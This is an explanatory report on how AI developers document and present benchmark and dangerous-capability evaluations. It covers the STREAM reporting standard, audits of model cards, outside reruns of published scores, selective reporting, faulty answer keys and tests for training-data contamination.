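| Model performance | 3 | The error margin and number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no human comparison |
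| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

At most 23 of the criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. For instance, one set applies if people grade the answers and another if a model does. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

STREAM rates only how well a company reports its tests, so a badly designed test can get full marks if it is described well enough for readers to see the flaws. The information also has to be in the model report itself, so Google would get no credit for test methods it describes on a separate page.

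One criterion is that a company should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. An easy test is useful for ruling one out, because a model that fails it almost certainly lacks the ability, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model has it. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert-level skill, while a higher score is only minor evidence of danger and means that more testing is needed. The company should also state whether it set the threshold before or after it saw the score.

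Another criterion requires the company to report ablations of the testing conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or to state that it ran none. A company that ran none gets full credit if it explains why. In the standard's own example, an invented model scores 47.3% under normal conditions, 52.6% with additional software around it, and 63.7% when it also gets a larger budget and the company counts the best of five answers. The last step changes two things at once, but that matters less in a safety report, where the main question is how high the score can go, than it would for a claim about Heron's memory layer.

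To meet the most demanding criterion, a company must state its falsification conditions, meaning the evidence that would have led it to a different conclusion. In the example, a company gives the British and American government AI institutes a list of five warning signs before testing starts. If three of them appear, it will put the model in a higher risk category. One sign is that the model raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. Agreeing on the signs and the threshold in advance makes it harder to reinterpret an awkward result later. Reuel and colleagues similarly recommend that a company predicting future performance give its assumptions, its uncertainty bounds or the results that would prove the prediction wrong.

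STREAM also asks companies to report notable disagreements about what the results mean. Its example describes a safety team of eight in which three members objected to the risk rating, and explains how the company dealt with each objection. A company with no disagreements to report has to say so. A company could still falsely claim there were none, but that would be more serious than failing to mention them.

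### How three reports from spring 2025 compare

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. For most of the tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately and resolved disagreements with the third analyst. The three analysts sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and invited objections before finalizing them.

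Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that at least one report fully met. No report even partly met the remaining seven, which included giving example questions, full details of elicitation and concrete falsification conditions.

The figure of 16 combines the best parts of all three reports, and no single test came close to it. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, Anthropic's met 11 of 23 and Google's met 5 of 19. Quality also varied within a report, and another of OpenAI's tests met only 8 of 22. Often one company included what another left out. On a virology test that all three used, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labeled intervals. Many of the gaps would therefore take little effort to close.

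The virology test shows how an undisclosed limitation can change what a result seems to mean. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, developed this test of laboratory troubleshooting with academic and other partners. OpenAI used an early version in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. A reader would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio recommends a much harder format, in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

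The easier format may have missed the improvement because scores were already near its ceiling. This limitation undermines the inference that the two models were equally capable. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and it could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after the o3 report. But a sentence on what the easier format might miss would have helped. OpenAI explained its changes to another biology test, ProtocolQA, very clearly in the same report.

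Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published human scores to its chart and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests, with the differences on the other three plausibly within the margin of error. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder format of that test. Even so, a report on weapons risk gives readers a very different picture if it shows that the model is about as good as an expert, rather than only better than the last Gemini.

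There are good reasons not to judge the companies too harshly on this audit. McCaslin and colleagues published the standard in August 2025, after all three reports had come out. All three auditors had also helped write the standard, and they accept that reasonable people could score some items differently. Three reports are too few to show much about the whole industry, though the companies that published less would presumably have done worse.

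Nobody seems to have repeated the audit on newer models, and STREAM still appears to be at version 1. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' tests in less depth. It shows another kind of gap, since Anthropic concentrated on biological risks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran no evaluations of chemical ones.

### A model report from September 2026

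Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 is a useful check on whether reporting has improved. A rough comparison with some of the same criteria, without the double scoring that Reed and colleagues used, comes out like this:

| What STREAM asks for | Met? | What the chemical and biological section contains |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that rule a danger in or out | Partly | A "notable" score for each automated test, but no score that would settle the question |
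| An example question and answer | No | Descriptions of the tasks only |
| Details of elicitation | Partly | Time limits, token budgets and tools for the newer tests, but no prompts |
| Error margins and number of runs | Mostly | Eight attempts per model on the two newer tests, 95% intervals on two older ones |
| Alternative testing conditions | Yes | For example, one test under five combinations of software and data |
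| Human comparison | Mostly | 57 skilled participants on one test, an expert average on another |
| Falsification conditions | No | The weaknesses that kept the model below the threshold, but not the results that would have put it above |
| Notable disagreements | Partly | Differences between expert testers, but none among staff |

The gaps that Reed and colleagues found in every report are still the weakest points here. A change of policy may partly explain this. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of an earlier Anthropic card, the version of the company's safety policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall judgment. That choice is defensible because no single test can determine whether a model is dangerous. Reed and colleagues accept that such judgments are harder to register in advance, but would still like companies to publish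 examples of results that would raise the risk rating.

The card is much better at disclosing the limitations of its tests. Anthropic changed the software for the virology test and reports scores from both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 in the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower in the new one (0.55 to 0.59), so a difference of 0.03 or 0.04 on this test means very little. For another test, on evading the screening of DNA orders, Anthropic warns that a design that scores well may not work biologically. It plans to retire that test but still published the result.

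It also reports that two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4. With only three chemistry ratings, an average would mean very little.

In a test of designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5.1 normally got one million tokens and up to two hours of computing with its tools. In a second condition, it got two million tokens and 24 hours, along with eight scored reports from an older model's attempts. It improved on every measure, and Anthropic took this as evidence that the model can learn from earlier attempts. But the comparison is confounded, because some or all of the improvement may have come from the larger limits.

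*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the card, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably doesn't cross the higher threshold. But it estimates, by comparing wages with token prices, that the human participants in the RNA test had two to ten times the model's resources, and it suggests that the model could have done better with more. The estimate is very uncertain because money is a crude way to compare human work with a model's. Running the model with the larger budget and without the old reports would do much to settle both questions.

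The review's other complaints are that the conclusion depends on the judgment of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the overall biological risk. Anthropic did involve outsiders in the testing, such as Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that graded the RNA designs. Anthropic also acknowledges in the card that its automated tests are not enough by themselves, and that even experienced researchers find it difficult to get the most scientific help out of a model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic has since released.

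### Details too dangerous or valuable to publish

STREAM lets a company omit dangerous details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that body's statement about them (called third-party attestation). For example, the body can confirm that the company used a thorough method to get the best performance out of its model, without describing the method. A company can also publish a test question with the pathogen's name and the key steps blacked out, which still shows readers how hard the question is.

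In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, proposed tiers for reporting biological safety tests. The public gets the general picture, and smaller, trusted groups get the more sensitive details. This is more realistic than a choice between full publication and secrecy, but people outside the trusted groups still can't tell whether a company restricted something because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. Attestation by an outside body addresses that problem if the body sees everything and can speak freely.

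An outsider can also run its own tests. SecureBio had access to two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the tests. The model beat all the human expert scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests, but the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. OpenAI switched off the filters again for the tests behind SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Published results from an outsider are stronger evidence than a statement that the company's own work was sound. But they don't show whether the company's unpublished tests were sound, and eight days is a short time to look for a model's best performance.

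Companies withhold other information for commercial or security reasons. Anthropic's card gives a fairly clear description of what would change the company's assessment of one risk, that AI might dramatically speed up AI research. The company looks for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI, and has not seen one. But it removed many of the measurements behind that finding from the public version of its risk report because they are sensitive, so readers can't check how close it is to a doubling.

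In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies disclosed least about their training data, the computation they used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 points each out of 100. Meta fell from 60 points to 31 in a year and Mistral from 55 to 18, though the harder questions that year probably explain part of both drops. The index measures disclosure in general, so a high score doesn't mean that a company is frank about its models' weaknesses.

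### Research that never appears

A limitations section can't inform readers if the company never publishes the study. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had stopped a study that compared Gemini unfavorably with rival models, and had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publication might have looked hostile. DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserve its teams' ability to publish and contribute to research. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws.

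In December 2025 WIRED reported something similar about OpenAI's economic research. Anonymous sources said the company had grown reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy, such as job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left the economic research team, had warned colleagues of a tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company should not avoid hard subjects but also had to build solutions to the problems it raised. A spokesperson said OpenAI had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of the team's work.

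Both stories rely largely on unnamed sources, and outsiders can't judge whether the unpublished studies were any good. Companies also have legitimate reasons to delay a paper, such as protecting an invention or fixing a security flaw first. But all the reported cases except the paper on ChatGPT would make the public record more favorable to the companies.

Medicine partly addresses the problem of unreported results by having researchers register clinical trials before they start, so that others can notice if the results never appear. An AI company could do the same with its planned safety tests, and could register the sensitive ones privately with a government institute. The company could still withhold a result, but someone outside it would know the result existed.

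## Do companies' scores hold up when outsiders rerun the tests?

Outsiders who reran the companies' models on one well-known science test got almost the same scores as the companies. On harder or more elaborate tests, the results have sometimes differed widely, usually because the company and the outsider had tested different things under the same name.

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, the test of 198 science questions, with its own runs. From each of eight developers it took the best model that it had tested itself:

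| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
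| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap between the company's score and its own by the standard error of its own score. For GPT-5 that gives 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55. The result must exceed 1.96 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the eight exceeds 1. The rerun of Grok 4 came within half a point of xAI's figure. Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

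This test could only have caught large exaggerations, though. With a standard error of 2.0 points, a gap has to reach about 4 points to be significant, and with a standard error of 3.2 it has to reach about 6, so a company that had added 3 points to its score would have passed.

Pooling the models gives a sharper test. Mistral has to be left out, because it published no GPQA score and Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. The other seven gaps add up to 8.0 points, so the average is 1.1 in the companies' favor. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is the square root of the summed squares, divided by seven:

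√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²)/7 = √51.2/7 ≈ 1.0

The 95% interval for the average gap runs from about −0.9 to 3.1 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no exaggeration to an average of three points. Six of the seven gaps favor the company. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, at least six would favor the company about one time in 16, so the pattern suggests exaggeration but doesn't establish it.

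The independence assumption is questionable because something in Epoch AI's setup could lower every model's score slightly, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its method would not reveal this. The calculation also ignores the chance error in the companies' own scores. But everyone used the same 198 questions, so a question-by-question comparison might show that some of the small gaps are real.

The bigger limitation is that this covers only one simple benchmark and one model per company, all from 2025 or earlier. The benchmark is a multiple-choice test, which leaves a developer little to adjust. Across a wider mix of benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues found that where a score had a second source, the two figures differed by more than 5% just over half the time.

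### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult math problems, most of them unpublished, that Epoch AI built with help from more than 60 mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve 25% of them. Epoch AI published its own result for the released model on April 18, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The model scored about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*).

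The 15-point gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI's test had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290, so the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, a quarter of the gap.

The change in the problem set can't explain all of it either. Suppose the 290 problems included the original 180, of which o3 had solved about 45. Even if it had failed all 110 additions, it would have scored 45/290, or about 16%.

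That leaves the model and the way OpenAI ran it. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests and had tested an early version of o3. The foundation said the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI similarly said the company had optimized the released model for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ.

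OpenAI's 25% score may well have been accurate for the model it tested in December. The company also published a lower figure at the time, close to what Epoch AI later found. But customers could not buy the system that scored 25%, and outsiders could not rerun the test on it.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. It has the solutions to all but 50 of them, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. The public learned of the funding only when OpenAI announced its record score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI admitted that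 it should have been more open.

A company that holds the answers to a test could train on them, deliberately or by accident. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said at the time that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. The agreement left Epoch AI free to publish results for any model, and it published a score for a model from OpenAI, its sponsor, that was less than half of what OpenAI had announced.

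### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena is a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, which put the model in second place.

The version that earned that rating, which Meta's announcement did describe as an "experimental chat version", was not the one people could download. When LMArena added the downloadable version a few days later, it ranked about 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental model to appeal to human voters. LMArena changed its policies afterward. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was optimized for chat. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumor that the company had trained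 Llama 4 on test questions.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results. He told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. If so, each score may have been correct for some model, but a customer could not get all of them from a single model.

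### How much does it help to enter many versions?

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that a few large developers could test many variants privately on LMArena and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from the site's contests, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Developers can use this data to tune their models to voters' tastes. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, so they had both inside knowledge and a stake in the outcome.

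LMArena disputed the paper. It said that some figures were wrong, that every developer was welcome to submit models for testing, and that a developer that submits fewer variants than a rival has not been treated unfairly. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that the public can't try.

The statistical part of the complaint is easy to check with an invented case. Suppose the developer of Heron 2 enters several versions that are all equally good, with a true rating of 1400. Each measured rating has a standard error of 8 points because the number of votes is limited. The developer publishes the highest:

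| Versions entered | Average of the highest rating | Excess over the true rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1400 | 0 |
| 2 | 1404.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1409 | 9 |
| 10 | 1412 | 12 |
| 27 | 1416 | 16 |

The excess is the standard error multiplied by a number that depends only on how many versions there are (0.56 for two, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27). Another way to see it is to ask how often a version gets lucky by at least 12 points. For a single version, the chance is 6.7%. For at least one of 27, it is

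1 − (1 − 0.067)²⁷ ≈ 0.85

This can happen without cheating. All 27 ratings are measured honestly, and the developer only has to withhold all but the highest.

Sixteen points is a modest advantage. On the chess scale, a model rated 16 points above a rival should win about 52% of their contests. But that can move a model up a few places when the leading models are close together. The advantage shrinks after release if the site keeps collecting votes on the published version, because chance is as likely to lower the new results as to raise them.

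Real variants aren't equally good, so the highest-rated one is usually also a better model. Customers benefit from that if the company releases the version it chose. Most of Llama 4 Maverick's rise from 32nd place to second must have come from the customization rather than luck.

On an ordinary benchmark the effect is smaller, because all the versions answer the same questions and share part of the luck.

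### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI announced in its September 2026 launch post that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. ARC Prize ran the test itself and confirmed that score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports a score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness.

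The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long sessions. ARC Prize tested Astra in both at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
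|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did without the adapter at maximum effort. Its best score cost about $19,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 without it.

OpenAI had argued for these settings in late July, about five weeks before the launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it reached 175,000 characters. The older GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to keep working out each game afresh. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarizing the record raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI pointed out that its own products use both settings.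 ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

Both positions are reasonable. The adapter's score is relevant to developers who use OpenAI's recommended settings, and the standard score to people comparing models under the same minimal conditions. ARC Prize accepts this distinction and said it would report both scores, with labels, from then on.

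Many news outlets misleadingly compared scores from different harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage did the same. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still an enormous improvement over 7.8%.

The same pattern returned in November. ARC Prize's results page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the foundation's standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra as 70.3%. The adapter's score can barely rise further, so the standard score is now more informative for comparing new OpenAI models with old ones. But the results page gives only one score per model and doesn't name the harness. Its ARC-AGI-3 column lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% from one harness and GPT-6's 99.95% from the other, so a reader could easily repeat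 the journalists' mistake.

### Scores that changed after the launch

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra also shows how unsettled a company's own numbers can be. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page for Fortune and found that five metrics had changed within hours of its first appearance. These are some of the changes:

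| Score | First copy, September 3 | About three hours later | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

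Most of the first changes made Astra look better, but the last one favored the older model, and two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test went up, according to TNW. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, harness and run. It said it had made corrections to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. It has since changed the ExploitBench figure back to 5.5% and put the higher one in a footnote.

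All the math scores, including Astra's unchanged 97.6%, are consistent with a test of 41 problems. If so, Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then to 34. A different run or setting could plausibly explain a change of four problems. But the change lowered a competitor's score by ten points on launch day, and readers of the second version couldn't tell that there had been an earlier one.

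Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found almost no details in Astra's system card about the method behind the hallucination rate, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI partly defended OpenAI, telling Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, harness and grading are still changing. He suggested that companies should state what changed whenever they revise a published figure. OpenAI already does this at the top of its system card, so it could presumably do so in a launch post too.

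Like OpenAI's own test, an outside test found a much lower hallucination rate for Astra than for its predecessor, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's figure of 4.2%. TNW reports that on a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, Astra's rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor. These rates differ so much from OpenAI's because Artificial Analysis counts only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know.

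The same tester's results gave less support to OpenAI's description of Astra as the world's most intelligent model. Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, level with the model it replaced and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI could answer that its claim rests on other tests, and an index score depends on which tests its makers include. But customers who needed an all-round model had good reason to check more than OpenAI's own table.

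### False numbers and selective ones

A score can be real but selective, meaning that the company chose the model version, setting or benchmark because the result looked good. This differs from a false score, which the company could not reproduce with the model and settings it names. Most of the cases above involve selective scores, or at least nobody has shown otherwise. OpenAI's 25% came from a version of o3 that it didn't sell, Meta's 1417 came from a version of Llama 4 that people couldn't download, and the 99.9% came from the more favorable of two harnesses.

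Rerunning a test can expose a false score, but it is a poor way to detect selective reporting. An outsider who uses the same model and settings will get the same flattering result. To find out how selective the company was, the outsider would need to know about the tests it ran but didn't publish.

The closest thing to such a record is a study of what companies publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned in their launch announcements for 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, a math competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

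This makes it hard to compare models, but the problem is smaller than it looks from the percentages, which count a benchmark that appears in one announcement the same as one that appears in 60. A row picked from a launch table is therefore more likely to allow a comparison than a benchmark picked from the full list. Some of the rare benchmarks probably suit only specialized models, such as audio models, and others were new that year.

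Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but developers presented it as a test of coding in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. In others they listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI once placed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A company can therefore use the same score to support several claims.

Companies also have a growing role in writing the tests. In the study, 43.9% of benchmark authors worked in industry and 39.0% at universities. For benchmarks published in 2025 and used by Western developers, the industry share was 64.5%. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created. A company that writes its own tests decides what counts as success, though it may also know better than anyone what its customers need tested.

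Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work more as flexible tools for telling a story of progress than as standard measurements. The data clearly show that companies are inconsistent in which benchmarks they highlight, but not why. The researchers could not see which benchmarks the companies had run and left out, and they did not study model cards, where some of the missing scores may appear.

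### How to check a company's score

Suppose a reader wants to check the claim that Heron 2 scores 71% on LedgerFix. The work has four steps.

1. Match the version and settings. The reader needs the exact name of the model, the version of the benchmark, the harness, the effort level and the number of attempts. The benchmark's version is easy to overlook. GPT-6 Astra's 61 on the Artificial Analysis index dates from September 2026, and the firm brought in a harder index the next day. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the same model at about 57. Anyone who compared a newer model's score with the old 61 would underestimate the progress since then.

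2. Find a rerun. The benchmark's own leaderboard is a good place to start, followed by testers such as Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. It is worth checking that the tester ran the model itself, since some leaderboards accept scores from developers, and whether the developer paid for the benchmark or has its answers.

3. Compare the gap with its error. Suppose an outsider runs heron-2-0914 once on all 400 programs, with the published harness and settings, and gets 65%. If the company's 71% also came from a single run and the reader has only the two totals, the standard error of the six-point gap is about 3.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 12.4. That isn't enough to contradict the company. But suppose both sides publish their results for each program, and 40 programs worked only in the company's run while 16 worked only in the outsider's. The standard error is then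 √56/400, or 1.9 points, and the gap is more than three times as large. Luck is now a poor explanation, and the reader should look for a difference in the setup before accusing anyone of making up the number.

4. Ask what the company left out. Heron 1's launch table is useful here, because a benchmark that the company used last time and dropped this time may have gone badly. (It may also have become too easy.) Other clues are rivals without a score, tests that only the company can run, and a result described as the best of an unstated number of versions. Baack and colleagues' public tool shows which other developers highlighted a given benchmark in 2025. If most of Heron's competitors report a common coding test and Heron's developer reports only LedgerFix, the reader can ask the company for the missing score or pay for a run on the public model.

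## When can a reproducible score still mislead?

A rerun can confirm a benchmark score without showing that the score measures what the developer claims. Suppose an outsider reruns LedgerFix on Heron 2 and gets the same 71% as the developer. If 20 of the 400 programs come with tests that fail a correct repair, both testers have marked good repairs as wrong, and another rerun would repeat the error. A reproducible score can also mislead if the model saw the answers in training, if it cheated, or if the tasks have little to do with the ability in the benchmark's name.

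### Faulty tests

SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from a real open-source project and asks for a code change, which hidden tests then grade. Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented the smaller set as a more reliable measure, and AI companies came to routinely report scores on it when launching models.

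OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 cases, the tests required a detail that was missing from the bug report. For example, one set of tests required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix without that name failed. In another 26 cases, the tests checked for work beyond what the bug report described. One bug report described a single fault, but the original programmers had fixed three at once and the tests covered all three.

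The 59.4% applies only to the difficult problems that OpenAI chose to audit. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated, and there may be more among the 362 that the audit left out. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed". If all 82 problems were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best model had already reached 80.9%.

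OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then retracted that recommendation too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, while human engineers found 249. The best model had scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Even by the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so that model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks raise scores because their tests are too lax and let an incomplete fix pass. The human reviewers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

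Epoch AI's FrontierMath had similar trouble, even though expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed it. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) estimated from a second review of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which covers the corrected version of June 12. Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. The conflicting o3 scores from 2024 and 2025 both came from the uncorrected version.

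Scores rose after the correction. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a marketing agency, reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, the hardest tier, and attributes most of the increase to the correction. These percentages fit 17 right answers out of 48 before and 29 out of 40 after. Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in this tier, so the correction could explain all 12 extra right answers only if GPT-5.5 had been right on every corrected problem. That's possible, but something else probably also changed between the two runs.

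Better models also make faulty answer keys easier to find. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the researchers took these back to the physicists who had supplied them, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each case. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Chandra and colleagues also found that two questions left a convention open, and they changed the answer key to accept each choice the agents had made.

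Checking only the answers marked wrong can bias a model's score upward, because corrections can then only raise it. An auditor should also check a random sample of the answers marked right. Outsiders can do this if the questions are public, and a good place to start is with questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key. The developer should report the benchmark's known faults and how reviewers looked for them. If it has a list of faulty questions, it should also report a second score that excludes them.

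### Contamination

Answers can easily leak into a model's training data by accident, because tests such as SWE-bench draw their problems from public code that many companies train on.

Evaluators can detect contamination by comparing a model's score on older questions with its score on questions written after its training data ends. A lower score on the new questions suggests contamination, unless they are harder.

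Testers can reduce that problem by altering old questions. Suppose an outsider takes 100 LedgerFix programs and changes the names and amounts without changing the faults. Heron 2 repairs 71 of the originals and 58 of the altered versions. The outsider then runs the same comparison on a model whose training ended before LedgerFix came out, to check whether the alterations made the programs harder. If that model loses 3 points, roughly 10 of Heron 2's 13 lost points probably come from exposure to the originals.

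The most direct method is a recall test, which checks whether a model can recite material it should never have seen. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each SWE-bench Verified problem for up to 15 turns, while AI judges rated the answers and checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID number. A model's failure to recall is less conclusive, because it may have learned something useful from a solution without being able to recite it.

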